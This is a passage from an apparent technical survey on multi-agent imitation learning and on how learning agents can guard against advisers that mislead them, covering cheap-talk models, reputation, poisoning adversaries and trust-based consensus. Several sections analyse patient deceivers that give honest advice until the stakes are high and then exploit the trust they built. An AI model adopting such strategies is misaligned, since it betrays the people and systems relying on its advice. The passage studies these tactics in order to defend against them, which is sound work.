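HACPO also uses only one ability ratio per pair of models in each batch, so it treats the weaker model as weaker on every problem. In one pair, the 1.7-billion-parameter model had a higher success rate than the 4-billion-parameter model on 627 of 7,424 problems (8.4%). On those problems, HACPO still reduced the influence of the smaller model's answers on the larger model. A separate ratio for each type of problem could correct this, but HACPO would have fewer answers for estimating each ratio.

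## Copying when the best action depends on the other players

Unlike a correct answer to a mathematics problem, a good choice of road may stop being good when someone else copies it. Suppose two drivers travel between the same towns, and each can take road A or road B. If they take different roads, the driver on A gets a reward of 2 and the driver on B gets 1. If they take the same road, they block each other and both get 0. The table gives the learner's reward.

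| | Expert on A | Expert on B |
|---|---|---|
| Learner on A | 0 | 2 |
| Learner on B | 1 | 0 |

The expert takes A and earns 2. A learner that copies it earns 0, while its best response, B, earns 1, so the gain from copying is −1. Copying also reduces the expert's reward from 2 to 0.

As with the two identical apple pickers at the fork, the expert is honest and skilled. A learner that judged the choice by its own reward would notice after one trip that copying was a mistake, but it might then wrongly conclude that A is a bad road, even though A is the best road whenever the expert is on B. The learner therefore has to estimate a value for each combination of roads and predict which road the other driver will take. That prediction can depend on the learner's own behaviour. If the expert responds to a blocked road by moving to B, a learner that keeps copying ends up with 2.

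Multi-agent imitation learning avoids the basic mistake by copying whole groups. It trains one policy, or clone, for each position using records of experts playing together, so the clone in the second position learns to take B. This only works if the records follow a single convention. Suppose the experts toss a coin each morning to decide who gets A. Clones that learn separately and can't see the coin would each take A half the time and block each other on half the days. Each would average 0.75, compared with 1.5 for the experts.

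### Exploitability

A group of clones can perform well together and still give one member a reason to do something else. Exploitability is the most that any one player could gain by deviating from the learned joint policy while the others keep following it:

$$\text{Exploitability}(\pi) = \max_i \left[\, \max_{\pi_i'} V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi) \,\right]$$

Here $V_i$ is player *i*'s expected total reward, π is the learned joint policy, and $\pi_{-i}$ is the part of it that the other players follow. If both drivers take A, either could gain 1 by switching to B, so the exploitability is 1. If they take different roads, neither can gain by switching, so the exploitability is 0 and the joint policy is a Nash equilibrium. The driver on B would prefer to have A to itself, but it can't get that by changing only its own choice.

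A more common measure in imitation learning is the value gap, which is the most that any player loses compared with the expert in its position when everyone follows the learned policies. The two measures can differ. If the clones swap roads, the driver that should have had A loses 1, but the exploitability is still 0.

### Situations the experts never enter

The opposite disagreement is more dangerous, because clones can match the experts perfectly and still be exploitable. Suppose two drivers who both take road A would meet at a narrow bridge. If neither gives way, both get 0, as before. If one gives way, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 2. The expert on A never gives way, so the other expert stays on B, and they never meet at the bridge.

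Clones of these two experts also take A and B and earn what the experts earned, so the value gap is 0. But the records contain no example of what the A expert does at the bridge, so a clone that always gives way there fits them as well as one that never does. If the clone gives way, the B driver can switch to A and get 2 instead of 1, so the exploitability is 1. More records of the same experts would not help, because the A expert's behaviour at the bridge keeps the B expert away.

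Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* that this problem can be severe. They study a mediator, such as a navigation app, that learns to recommend actions from an expert's recommendations, such as those of an earlier version of the app. Drivers may ignore a recommendation if they expect to do better. The proof uses a game in which the learned mediator produces the same states and actions as the expert, with the same frequencies, when everyone obeys. But the gain from disobeying the learned mediator grows in proportion to the length of the game.

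*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) adapts the proof to games without a fixed end. With a discount factor of 0.9, no player can earn more than 10, but one player could gain at least 9 by deviating. Both players receive the same reward, so the deviation would help them both, and high exploitability doesn't always mean that someone will get hurt. In a zero-sum game, though, the other player loses whatever the deviating player gains.

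### When matching the experts is enough

Bergerault and colleagues looked for conditions that rule out such failures in games with any number of players, where the experts form a Nash equilibrium. They first assumed perfect imitation. If the clones reproduce how often the experts take each joint action in each state, and the experts visit every state, the clones' exploitability is zero. Both conditions are necessary in general. In the bridge example, the experts don't visit every state.

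In a three-state game designed to show why actions matter, the experts visit each state equally often and earn an average of 2/3 per step. If one player always chooses the other action, the pair still visits the states equally often but loses 1 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the exploitability is at least 16.7 out of a possible 20. A learner that sees only which states the group visits could make this mistake.

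Real clones also make errors in states the experts do visit. Let ε be the average difference between a clone's action probabilities and its expert's, summed over actions, for the worst clone. For *n* players whose experts all have dominant strategies, meaning policies that are best responses whatever the others do, Bergerault and colleagues prove that

$$\text{Exploitability} \le \frac{2n\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

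With two players and γ at 0.9, the bound is 400ε, so ε must be at most 0.0025 to guarantee an exploitability of at most 1. If each expert always takes the same action in a given state, its clone can choose a different action in at most about one step in 800.

This result covers the easiest case. Neither driver in the road example has a dominant strategy, because each driver's better road depends on the other driver's choice. Copying failed in that example because of this dependence.

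For other games, Bergerault and colleagues add a term δ(ε) to the numerator, which measures how far a player's best response can move from its expert's policy when the other players' clones have errors of up to ε. It ranges from 0, which gives the bound above, to 2, which makes the bound useless. In the road game without the bridge, the B driver's best response is to stay on B unless the other driver's clone strays onto B on at least a third of trips. If both clones err on 1% of trips, the exploitability is only about 0.02. With the bridge, the B driver's best response can change even when ε is zero.

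In a test of the bound using a game of tag on a six-cell grid, both δ and the exploitability tended to rise with the cloning error. But a designer generally can't look up δ for a new game. Even when the game is fully known, computing the lowest exploitability compatible with a given imitation error is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a problem with no known efficient solution.

### How much data, and when to ask the experts

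Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, calculated how many recorded games cloning needs. Their main results are for two-player zero-sum games in which the experts play a Nash equilibrium. The exploitability of the clones, added up over both players, is with high probability at most

$$C \cdot \frac{8}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{|S|\,|A|\,\log^2(2|S|/p)}{N}}$$

where *N* is the number of recorded games, |*S*| the number of states, |*A*| the larger of the two players' numbers of actions, and *p* the probability that the bound fails. The coefficient *C* covers the situations the experts avoid. For each player, it takes the best response to the other player's clone, lets that response play against the other player's expert, and compares how often each state comes up with how often the two experts visit it. If a best response leads to a state that the experts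 never visit, *C* is infinite and the bound says nothing.

Even when *C* takes its lowest value of 2, the bound requires about 1.8 billion recorded games to guarantee a total of at most 1 with 95% probability in a game with 10 states, two actions and γ at 0.9. The bound may be loose, but Freihaut and colleagues prove that any method that learns only from existing records fails in some game with infinite *C*, even if it has unlimited records and knows exactly how actions change the state.

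They expect cloning to work well when each expert's policy is the only best response to the other's, but this condition isn't always enough. For example, taking road B is the only good reply to an expert that never gives way, but not to a clone that usually gives way. The same problem can occur in zero-sum games.

Two follow-ups refine the analysis. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) works out exactly how the amount of data needed depends on such a coefficient, and concludes that no method limited to existing records can learn at a faster rate than cloning. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) compares the features of states and actions instead of individual states and actions, which gives a coefficient that is never larger and may be smaller. For instance, if the bridge resembled other places where the experts do meet, their behaviour there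 could make up for the missing data from the bridge.

The alternative is to ask the experts what they would do. BLADES, a method from Tang and colleagues, simulates every way a player might deviate and asks the expert what to do in the resulting states. Their other method, MALICE, doesn't question the expert but requires the expert to have visited every state. It gives extra weight to records of the states that a deviating player would reach. Without this reweighting, the guarantee for cloning weakens in proportion to the rarity of the least-visited state. With 1,000 states, the guarantee is a thousand times weaker even when the records are spread evenly across them.

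Tang and colleagues did not test either method in experiments, and both would be impractical as described. With 20 states and two actions, a player has about a trillion ways to deviate from the mediator's recommendations.

Freihaut and colleagues avoid this by considering only the deviations that matter. MAIL-BRO needs another program that can compute a best response to the current clones, and it queries the experts in states this response reaches. MURMAIL doesn't need such a program. Instead, it trains an opponent to reach states where a clone differs most from its expert, and queries the expert there. Under the guarantees, halving the exploitability requires four times as much data for cloning, 16 times as many queries for MAIL-BRO and 256 times as many for MURMAIL. In simulations of the game from their impossibility proof, cloning failed when *C* was infinite, but MURMAIL still reduced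 the exploitability. When *C* was finite, cloning could be more efficient.

None of this work requires a common team reward, but it does assume that each clone has the same reward function as the expert it replaces. If the new driver in the second position had no use for road B, the experts' equilibrium would give that driver no reason to stay on that road.

### Demonstrating one robot at a time

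Experts that always coordinate well never demonstrate how to recover from a partner's mistake. *R2BC* (Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to collect such demonstrations. A person controls one robot while the others follow the policies they have learned so far. After each attempt, the person moves to the next robot, and each robot periodically retrains on the demonstrations the person gave while controlling it.

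In the road example, if a person had already taught the first car to take A, they would see it there when controlling the second car and would take B. The person is responding to the partner the learner will actually have. Early on, that partner also makes errors, and the person shows how to deal with them.

Mattson and colleagues tested R2BC on four simulated tasks for teams of two or three, such as balancing a package on a beam or pushing a heavy one. A trained program acted as the demonstrator. R2BC matched or beat joint cloning, which learned from demonstrations where the program controlled the whole team at once. Results were unreliable when the other robots stood still or moved at random during the demonstrations, which suggests that it matters whether partners behave realistically.

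The researchers then gave 240 demonstrations themselves in a simulator for each method and task, and moved the resulting policies to three small wheeled robots. R2BC earned 3.25 times as much reward as joint cloning in a navigation task and 5.9 times as much when pushing a block. Only the block-pushing result was statistically significant (p = 0.013, compared with p = 0.077 in a one-tailed test for navigation). Each comparison used only five starting positions.

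Some of this advantage may come from giving each robot its own policy, rather than from demonstrating one robot at a time. R2BC uses separate policies, while joint cloning used one central policy for all three robots. Joint cloning improved considerably in two of the four simulated tasks when each robot had its own policy, but the researchers did not test that version on the physical robots.

R2BC assumes a team reward. Partners may make mistakes, but they don't try to gain at the team's expense, so the demonstrations may never include situations that a self-interested partner would create. Mattson and colleagues measured team reward but not exploitability, and left theoretical guarantees to future work.

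### Imitation as a start for reinforcement learning

Cloning also limits a team to roughly the demonstrator's level. Zhang, Mattson and Brown (2026), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use R2BC's policies only as a starting point. In IBMARL, each agent has a fixed R2BC policy and a second policy that learns from reward. At every step, both policies propose an action. During training, networks called critics, which receive every agent's observations and actions, estimate the team's total reward for each combination of proposals (eight combinations for three agents). The team usually carries out the combination with the highest estimate.

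Scoring combinations of actions matters when one agent's best action depends on another's. Suppose both drivers' imitation policies propose road A and both their learned policies propose road B. The drivers earn 0 if they both follow the same kind of policy, but a total of 3 if one follows its imitation policy and the other its learned policy, because they then take different roads.

An extra training term pulls each learned policy towards the imitation policy, mainly in states where the critics assign higher values to the imitated actions. After training, each agent uses only its learned policy, without the critics or the demonstrations.

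The researchers compared IBMARL with three other methods on versions of the same four tasks, mostly with rarer rewards. Two of these methods used the same demonstrations and one used none. Higher scores are better, and the Balance score is the success rate.

| Task | Demonstrator | R2BC policy | Best other method | IBMARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | −17.9 | −48.7 | −19.6 | −20.9 |
| Buzz Wire | −71.2 | −137.5 | −85.9 | −68.9 |
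| Balance | 0.372 | 0.287 | 0.014 | 0.423 |
| Transport | 37.2 | 15.7 | 0.35 | 21.3 |

IBMARL overtook the R2BC policy after about 47,000 steps in Navigation, compared with 122,000 for the next fastest method, and after 104,000 in Buzz Wire, compared with 296,000. In Balance and Transport, it needed more than 2 million steps, but the other methods never overtook the R2BC policy at all. The demonstrators in these two tasks succeeded only 37% and 28% of the time, so even a poor demonstrator can make a task learnable. Mixing the two kinds of proposal within a team helped only in Transport, where it raised the final score from 15.3 to 21.3.

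In a test with human demonstrations, one of the researchers gave 24 demonstrations in Buzz Wire, 13 of which reached the goal. IBMARL scored −87.7, compared with −143.4 for the R2BC policy and −109.4 for the best other method. All of these results come from simulations with five runs per method. IBMARL had three critics per agent while the other methods had one, which may account for part of the difference.

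Like R2BC, IBMARL assumes that the agents are a team. Their individual rewards may differ, but the method requires these rewards during training and maximises their average. Maximising the average can leave an agent with a reason to deviate. If two drivers sharing road A got 1.2 each, the team would still do best with one driver on each road, for a total of 3 instead of 2.4. But the driver on B would gain 0.2 by switching to A, and the driver already there would lose 0.8.

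## Guarding against agents that mislead on purpose

The rival at the fork turns left in view of the learner to influence what the learner believes, whereas a driver that switches to road A for its own gain doesn't care what the other driver believes.

The mushroom picker makes the same turn, but would do so even if nobody were watching. Its behaviour doesn't change when the learner gets better at interpreting it, so more data and better statistics help. The rival adapts, so a defence against deception has to work even when the deceiver knows about it. For example, if the learner decides to trust any agent that turns left ten times in a row, the rival will do that.

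Many advisers fall between these two. They want the learner to do fairly well, but not in quite the way the learner would choose.

### Advice from an interested adviser

Economists study such advisers with models of cheap talk, in which sending a message doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff and the listener can't verify the message. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model. In it, an adviser has information that the learner lacks. The adviser sends a message, and the learner then takes an action that affects them both.

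Suppose the apples lie somewhere along a path one mile long, and every spot is equally likely. The adviser knows the spot, θ. The learner chooses where to stop, *a*, and loses the square of the distance by which it misses. The adviser would like the learner to stop a little further on, by a distance *b* called the bias:

$$U_{\text{learner}} = -(a-\theta)^2, \qquad U_{\text{adviser}} = -(a-\theta-b)^2$$

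With a bias of 0.1, the adviser cannot credibly name the exact spot. If the learner took reports at face value, an adviser that knew the apples were at 0.5 would report 0.6. If the learner subtracted 0.1 from every report, the adviser would report 0.7.

A vaguer message can survive. Suppose the adviser says only "near" or "far", with the dividing line at *x*. The learner's best response to "near" is to stop in the middle of the near part, at *x*/2, and its best response to "far" is to stop at (1 + *x*)/2. For the adviser to have no reason to lie on either side of the line, it must be indifferent between the two messages when the apples are exactly at *x*. The place where it wants the learner to stop, *x* + *b*, must then lie halfway between the learner's two stopping places:

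$$x + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x}{2} + \frac{1+x}{2}\right) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x = \frac{1}{2} - 2b$$

With a bias of 0.1, the line is at 0.3, and the learner stops at 0.15 or 0.65. If the apples are at 0.25, the adviser wants the learner to stop at 0.35. Since 0.35 is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, the adviser truthfully says "near".

A third message is impossible at this bias of 0.1. *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides (Dean, 2017), derives the general pattern for a bias in the opposite direction. In the apple example, it means that each interval must be 4*b* longer than the one before. With three messages, the second interval would be 0.4 miles longer than the first and the third 0.8 miles longer than the first, and these extra lengths alone add up to more than the whole path. At a bias of 0.25, the second interval would have to be a full mile longer than the first, so even two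 messages don't fit and the adviser can tell the learner nothing.

Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this form under fairly general assumptions. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, corrected incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem stands. There is also always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the adviser talks at random and the learner ignores it.

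Without advice, the learner would stop in the middle and lose 0.083 on average, compared with 0.031 with two messages. The adviser also loses 0.041 on average, but would lose only 0.01 if it could commit to telling the truth. According to MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) lecture notes, advice is worth no more than babbling when the two sides' interests are completely opposed. The rival at the fork is close to that case, because it gains 0.1 per trip by misleading the learner and the learner loses 0.1.

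Ottaviani and Squintani (2015) point out that the adviser never deceives the learner in this model's equilibria. The learner knows the adviser's bias and corrects for it, so the conflict of interest only reduces how much information gets through. A learner that doesn't know what the adviser wants can't make this correction and can be deceived.

### When obeying is better than correcting

A learner can sometimes do better by obeying a biased adviser than by correcting for the bias. Suppose the learner's designer programs it to stop wherever the adviser tells it to, and the adviser knows this. The adviser then has no reason to be vague. It names a spot 0.1 miles beyond the apples, or the end of the path if that is nearer, and the learner loses about 0.009 on average, less than a third of what it loses with two messages. By the same calculation, obeying the adviser is better than ignoring it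 as long as the bias is below about a third of a mile.

This only works if the designer is confident that the bias is small. A hostile adviser would send the learner to whichever end of the path is further from the apples, and the learner would lose 0.58 on average by obeying. A 13% chance of meeting such an adviser is enough to make obedience worse than ignoring all advice.

Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) showed in *Noisy talk* that an unreliable channel can also help at almost every level of bias. They credit the idea to Roger Myerson, who imagined a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. Suppose the bias is 0.3, too large for ordinary messages to help, and the adviser can either send a pigeon to say "far" or stay silent. If about 7% of pigeons get lost, there is an equilibrium in which the adviser stays silent only when the apples are within 0.1 miles. The learner stops at 0.55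 if a pigeon arrives and at 0.25 if none does, and its average loss falls from 0.083 to 0.071. Because silence might mean a lost pigeon, the learner walks further than it would if silence proved that the apples were close, and this makes silence acceptable to an adviser that wants the learner to go too far.

The gain in this example is modest, and the probability of losing a pigeon has to be about right, so this would be delicate to build into a real system.

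### Asking a second adviser

A learner can also compare what several advisers tell it. This is easy if each adviser distorts its reports by a fixed amount. If one always adds 0.1 and another always subtracts 0.1, the average of their reports is exactly right.

Advisers that know the learner averages their reports will exaggerate more. Suppose each can report any number from 0 to 1. With the apples at 0.5, one adviser wants an average of 0.6 and the other wants 0.4, so each exaggerates further to offset the other until one reports 1 and the other 0. With the apples at 0.3, the upward adviser reports 0.8, the downward one reports 0, and the learner stops at 0.4. Averaged over the whole path, the learner's loss is about 0.009, barely less than if it had followed one adviser.

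Minozzi and Woon (2019) ran an experiment in which they varied the number of advisers and the size and direction of their biases. Decision makers did no better with two advisers than with one, whether or not the two were biased in the same direction. In every version, though, decision makers learned more than theory predicts, apparently because advisers exaggerated in a simple way and decision makers corrected for it.

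In some models, consulting several advisers can reveal the whole truth. If two advisers both know the exact answer and give different ones, at least one must be lying. Vespa and Wilson, in *Communication with Multiple Senders*, tested a setting where full revelation was possible in theory. It happened in particular versions of the experiment, but usually only part of the information got through. The advisers exaggerated, and the people they advised used different rules of thumb depending on which adviser was speaking.

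Small errors also weaken the theoretical result, because honest advisers who measured the spot slightly differently would disagree too. Lu (2017) considered only equilibria that hold up when advisers might observe the truth imperfectly, and found that advisers then reveal only part of what they know, as in the model with one adviser. The learner does best with advisers whose biases are small and point in opposite directions.

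A more basic difficulty for a designer is that advisers that seem separate may be under common control. If one owner controls two of three advisers, that owner can decide the result of any majority vote the learner relies on.

### Why a good record may prove nothing

Most trust rules for learners rely on past advice. If all 20 of an adviser's answers were correct, CLUE, the method from Love and colleagues that counts correct recommendations, would estimate the adviser's reliability at 21/22, or about 95%. That is a reasonable estimate for an adviser whose reliability never changes.

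Suppose instead that the adviser is equally likely to be honest or a deceiver, and that a deceiver copies an honest adviser exactly while the stakes are low. If both give good advice 90% of the time, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{honest} \mid \text{good advice}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 0.5$$

Whether an agent has given 20 good low-stakes answers or 2,000, the learner can use that record to correctly predict the quality of the next low-stakes answer, but not of the first high-stakes one.

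How much this matters depends on what the learner could lose. If good advice would gain it *G* and bad advice would cost it *L*, and the probability that the adviser is honest is *q*, the learner should follow the advice only if

$$qG > (1-q)L$$

If *q* is 0.5, advice about which of two similar paths to take is worth following as long as the learner could gain more than it could lose. Advice to cross an unknown river, where the learner could gain 1 or lose 100, is worth following only if *q* is above 0.99.

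Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled an adviser whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. Such an adviser has a reason to give accurate, valuable information because this builds its credibility. At some point, however, it may gain more by exploiting that credibility. The theory describes when this happens and explains how long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts.

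### Raising the stakes slowly

A learner can influence when cashing in pays. Suppose the stake in the first round is 1 and grows by a factor *g* in each later round. A deceiver gains the stake when the learner follows bad advice, and loses the stake when it has to give good advice, because the learner's success is its loss. The first piece of bad advice exposes it, and the learner never consults it again. If the deceiver gives good advice for *n* rounds and then deceives, its total is

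$$(\gamma g)^n - \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} (\gamma g)^t$$

where γ is its discount factor.

| Good rounds before deceiving | Total if stakes grow 1.5 times per round | Total if stakes triple each round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 1.70 |
| 2 | −0.53 | 3.59 |

These totals use a γ of 0.9. The turning point is where γ*g* equals 2, which means the stake grows about 2.2 times per round. If it grows more slowly, a deceiver does best by deceiving at once, when the stake is smallest. Good advice at low stakes is then evidence of honesty, because a deceiver would not have given it.

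The calculation depends heavily on the deceiver losing something when it gives good advice. If it loses nothing by giving good advice early, its total is $(\gamma g)^n$, and it does better by waiting whenever stakes grow by more than about 11% per round. A learner that asks an adviser many trivial questions before a large one is in this weaker position.

Dropping an adviser after one mistake also removes honest advisers. One that is right 90% of the time has only a 12% chance of lasting 20 rounds. A learner that forgives mistakes keeps more honest advisers but gives each deceiver several chances to mislead it.

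Human advisers protect their reputations when they expect to need them. *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) studied joint ventures in which a leader knew more than the followers about the likely returns and often gained more from investment. Leaders sometimes held back from recommending an investment that could have been profitable, which helped preserve their credibility. Concern for reputation can also make advice worse. An honest apple picker who knows that left is best today may still recommend right to avoid sounding like the rival, who would say "left".

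Chelărescu reviews the idea of detecting deceivers by repeatedly putting agents in tempting situations. He objects that this would be unethical, and notes that it assumes an agent identified as a transgressor will remain one. It would also miss a patient deceiver, which would recognise that the temptation is too small to risk its reputation for.

### Peer Learning's adversary

Derstroff and colleagues tested their trust rules against an adviser that deliberately gave bad advice. In the grid room, one member of the group always suggested moving away from the goal. The only reward came on reaching the goal, so until then steps in either direction earned nothing. The researchers took this design from earlier work on poisoning attacks, which aim to reduce a learner's long-term reward without a visible effect in the short term.

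Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1, γ is 0.9 and the learner is ten steps away. Moving closer is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, and moving away is worth 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31. The difference comes entirely from the learner's estimate of future reward. A learner that has never found the goal may value both steps at zero and so have no basis for distrusting the adversary. It first has to reach the goal a few times, by luck or with the help of honest peers.

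With the trust rules, groups learned much better than without them and still outperformed a solitary learner. Derstroff and colleagues show these results as learning curves and give no exact scores. Their conclusion that an adversary cannot harm Peer Learning is much stronger than the experiment supports.

The adversary in this test was about as easy to recognise as one that doesn't affect immediate reward can be. It gave bad advice from the start rather than first earning the learners' trust, gave it in every state rather than only where it would do the most damage, and never adapted to the learners. There was also only one adversary, and the learners all had the same goal, so they could pool their evidence.

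The rules would probably differ in how well they handle an adversary that starts out honest. The critic score ignores who made a suggestion, so a good record doesn't help an adversary raise it. Derstroff and colleagues consider ignoring the adviser a weakness, because a group that scores only the advice may find it hard to isolate a dishonest member. Trust values and the shared leaderboard do score the adviser, and a patient adversary would try to raise that score by giving honest advice first.

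The main version of Peer Learning averages the critic, trust and leaderboard scores after scaling each to lie between −1 and 1. Suppose an adversary has earned the top score of 1 on both trust and the leaderboard, but its suggestion gets the lowest possible critic score, −1. Its average is (−1 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 0.33. If the learner's own suggestion scores 1 with the critic and 0 on the other two, it also averages about 0.33, so the learner is equally likely to choose either one. A designer worried about adversaries could instead have the learner reject any suggestion whose critic score is far below that of its own. However, the learner would then reject more good advice early in training, when its value estimates are still wrong.

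### Learning which neighbours to ignore

False information can spread through honest members of a group that shares information. Chelărescu describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues on a cooperative team in the computer game *StarCraft II*. They reduced the team's win rate from 98.9% to zero by manipulating what one member observed.

In *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Fung, Hailes and colleagues (2022) studied a simpler case in which agents on a square grid had to agree on which of two values, 0 or 1, was correct. The correct value was always 1, and between 70% and 100% of the reliable agents started with it. At each step, every agent sent its value to its neighbours, then picked a value at random from its own and those it had received. Unreliable agents always sent 0.

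A reliable agent with four neighbours, one of them unreliable, has a 20% chance per step of adopting that neighbour's 0, and may then pass it on. If all agents trust each other, an unreliable agent keeps supplying zeros for as long as the process runs.

A method called RLTC lets each agent ignore particular neighbours. An agent begins every episode trusting all of its neighbours, and at each of 30 steps it can switch its trust in one of them on or off. Agents learn when to switch through Q-learning. An agent gets a reward of 1 if it and its neighbours all hold the correct value, and −1 otherwise.

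Fung and colleagues tested RLTC mainly on a grid of 16 agents, with between a quarter and all of them reliable, and repeated each test with 30 random arrangements. With RLTC, a larger share of reliable agents ended up with the correct value than when all agents trusted each other, a statistically significant difference. RLTC also helped when unreliable agents sent 0 or 1 at random, and it worked about as well on grids of up to 100 agents.

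However, the agents were not very good at identifying who was unreliable. They distrusted many reliable neighbours and often kept their own value instead. Even an agent that ignored everyone would keep its starting value, which was correct at least 70% of the time. Fung and colleagues compared RLTC with agents that trusted everyone and agents that knew who was reliable, but not with agents that trusted no one, so it is hard to know how much of the benefit came from choosing the right neighbours.

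The reward may be part of the problem. If the paper's formula covers all neighbours, an agent with a neighbour that always holds 0 gets −1 whatever it does, so the agents that most need to learn distrust cannot learn it from this reward. The researchers may have meant the formula to cover only reliable neighbours.

RLTC would also have trouble with an agent that deceives on purpose. An agent decides whom to ignore from its current list of trusted neighbours, without considering the messages it has received. It can learn over 20,000 training episodes that the neighbour to its left is unreliable, because that neighbour stays in place and behaves the same way throughout. But it would keep trusting a neighbour that was honest during training and lied afterwards. Training also needs a reward that depends on the correct answer, and a group still looking for that answer usually won't have such a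 reward.

### Rewards paid by other agents

All the defences that use the learner's own reward assume that other agents can't change it. Some algorithms let them change it to encourage cooperation, by adding payments from other agents to the reward from the environment. Suppose the rival offers the learner 0.2 per trip to take the left path. Left is now worth 0.7 to the learner and right is still worth 0.6, so the learner goes left and finds fewer apples. If payments don't reduce the giver's own reward, nothing limits such offers. Chelărescu describes how an agent with unlimited gifts could pay others to explore less in an apple-harvesting game, then keep most of the apples for itself. If the payment comes out of the rival's own reward, the rival has no reason to make the offer, because it would give up 0.2 to gain 0.1. Lupu and Precup, whose work Chelărescu reviews, found that gifts helped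 cooperation most when they came out of the giver's own reward. A designer can also record payments separately from the environment's reward and judge advice only by the environment's reward. Chelărescu suggests future research on letting agents refuse payments from givers with a bad reputation, but patient deceivers could exploit this as they could any other reputation system.

### Choosing a defence

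The defences rest on different assumptions, so a deceiver that gets past one may fail against another.

| Defence | What it assumes | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Checking advice against the learner's own values | The values are already roughly right, and no one else can alter the reward | Early training and unfamiliar situations |
| Limiting the stakes | The learner knows roughly how much an action could cost | Large decisions that it can't split into smaller ones |
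| Cross-checking advisers | The advisers are independent, or their biases are small and opposed | Collusion and shared biases |
| Reputation | The learner can recognise bad advice afterwards, and the adviser expects to need its reputation again | The last or largest decision |
| Trust-based consensus, as in RLTC | Training rewards the correct answer, and unreliable agents don't change | Agents that turn dishonest after training |

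For frequent, low-stakes choices such as the fork, checking advice against the learner's own values is usually enough, since the learner loses at most 0.1 per trip to a deceiver while it gathers evidence. Checking is harder at the river. Suppose an adviser with a perfect record on apples tells the learner that it can wade across at a certain spot. The learner has never been in the river, so its own values can't help it judge this advice. The adviser may have been accurate about apples only to gain the learner's trust, and a single mistake could be fatal.

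The learner could ask the adviser to cross first. An adviser that lied about the depth would then risk its own life, and Dean notes that having something to lose can keep a sender honest when talk alone cannot. The learner would still have to check that the adviser wasn't much taller, since water that is safe for a tall adviser could be too deep for the learner.

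## Testing whether a learner trusts the right agents

A common test of whether a learner trusts the right agents places it beside an expert with the same goal and measures how much the learner's score improves. A learner that copies everyone passes this test as easily as one that chooses carefully, because copying the expert is always right. To tell the two apart, the test has to include agents that the learner should not copy.

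### The cultural transmission measure

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, proposed a measure of how much an agent picks up from an expert and how well it remembers it afterwards. Cultural transmission, or CT, compares one trained agent's scores in three versions of a task that it has not seen before:

$$CT = \frac{A_{\text{full}} + A_{\text{half}} - 2A_{\text{solo}}}{2E}$$

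Here $A_{\text{full}}$ is the agent's score with the expert present throughout, $A_{\text{half}}$ is its score when the expert disappears halfway, and $A_{\text{solo}}$ is its score without the expert. $E$ is the expert's own score. An agent that doesn't use the expert has a CT near 0. An agent that follows the expert perfectly but is helpless alone has a CT near 0.75, because it scores $E$ with the expert, half of $E$ when the expert leaves midway, and 0 alone. If the agent also remembers what it saw, its CT approaches 1.

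The researchers used GoalCycle3D, a three-dimensional version of Ndousse and colleagues' game Goal Cycle, in which agents must visit goals in a hidden order. Coloured spheres replace the tiles, and the penalty for visiting a wrong one is 1 point instead of 1.5. The correct circuit gives the same reward in both directions, so with five spheres, a random guess at the circuit is right one time in 12.

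The agents had a memory and an extra training task, which was to estimate where the other player was. They trained beside a scripted expert that vanished and reappeared at random. Without the memory, the expert or the extra task, the agents' average score over ten runs was zero.

In an easy version with four spheres, CT rose to 0.75 as the agent learned to follow, then approached 1 as it learned to remember. CT then fell towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising, because the agent had learned to find the circuit by itself. A low CT can therefore mean that an agent ignores experts or that it no longer needs them. To keep CT high, the researchers made the training worlds harder when CT exceeded 0.85 and easier when it fell below 0.75.

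The trained agent could also learn from recordings of a human player. An earlier preprint of the work, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), reports a final CT of 0.85 with these recordings in empty worlds with four spheres, though from a single training run. CT was lower with five spheres.

In a further test, the expert showed one of the two correct directions. Over 1,000 trials, the agent went the same way as the expert in every circuit it completed. An agent that had worked out the circuit independently would have had no reason to match the expert's direction, so this is strong evidence that it was copying.

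### When a high score is a warning

Copying an expert faithfully is harmful when the demonstration is wrong. Bhoopchand and colleagues had an expert walk an incorrect circuit and then leave. The agent followed the expert and kept walking the same circuit after the expert left.

In a more worrying case from the preprint, the expert walked the correct circuit for 900 steps and then switched to an incorrect one, and the agent followed it into the mistakes. In another episode, the expert vanished after a correct start and the agent carried on correctly, so it could remember the right circuit. The researchers plotted only single episodes, which show that the agent can follow an expert into mistakes but not how often it does.

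The agent trained only with near-perfect experts, so it had no chance to learn when not to follow one. It could still remember the circuit with up to 30% random noise in the expert's movements but, like the methods that estimate skill, it was vulnerable to consistent errors.

The formula can even give a perfect score to a learner that copies a harmful demonstration. Suppose five spheres have the correct order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and a demonstrator walks 1, 3, 5, 2, 4 instead. By the game's rules, it earns 1 for the first sphere and loses 1 for every sphere after that, so after 11 spheres its score is −9. If a learner scores 0 alone and −9 in both of the other versions, then

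$$CT = \frac{(-9) + (-9) - 2\cdot 0}{2\cdot(-9)} = \frac{-18}{-18} = 1$$

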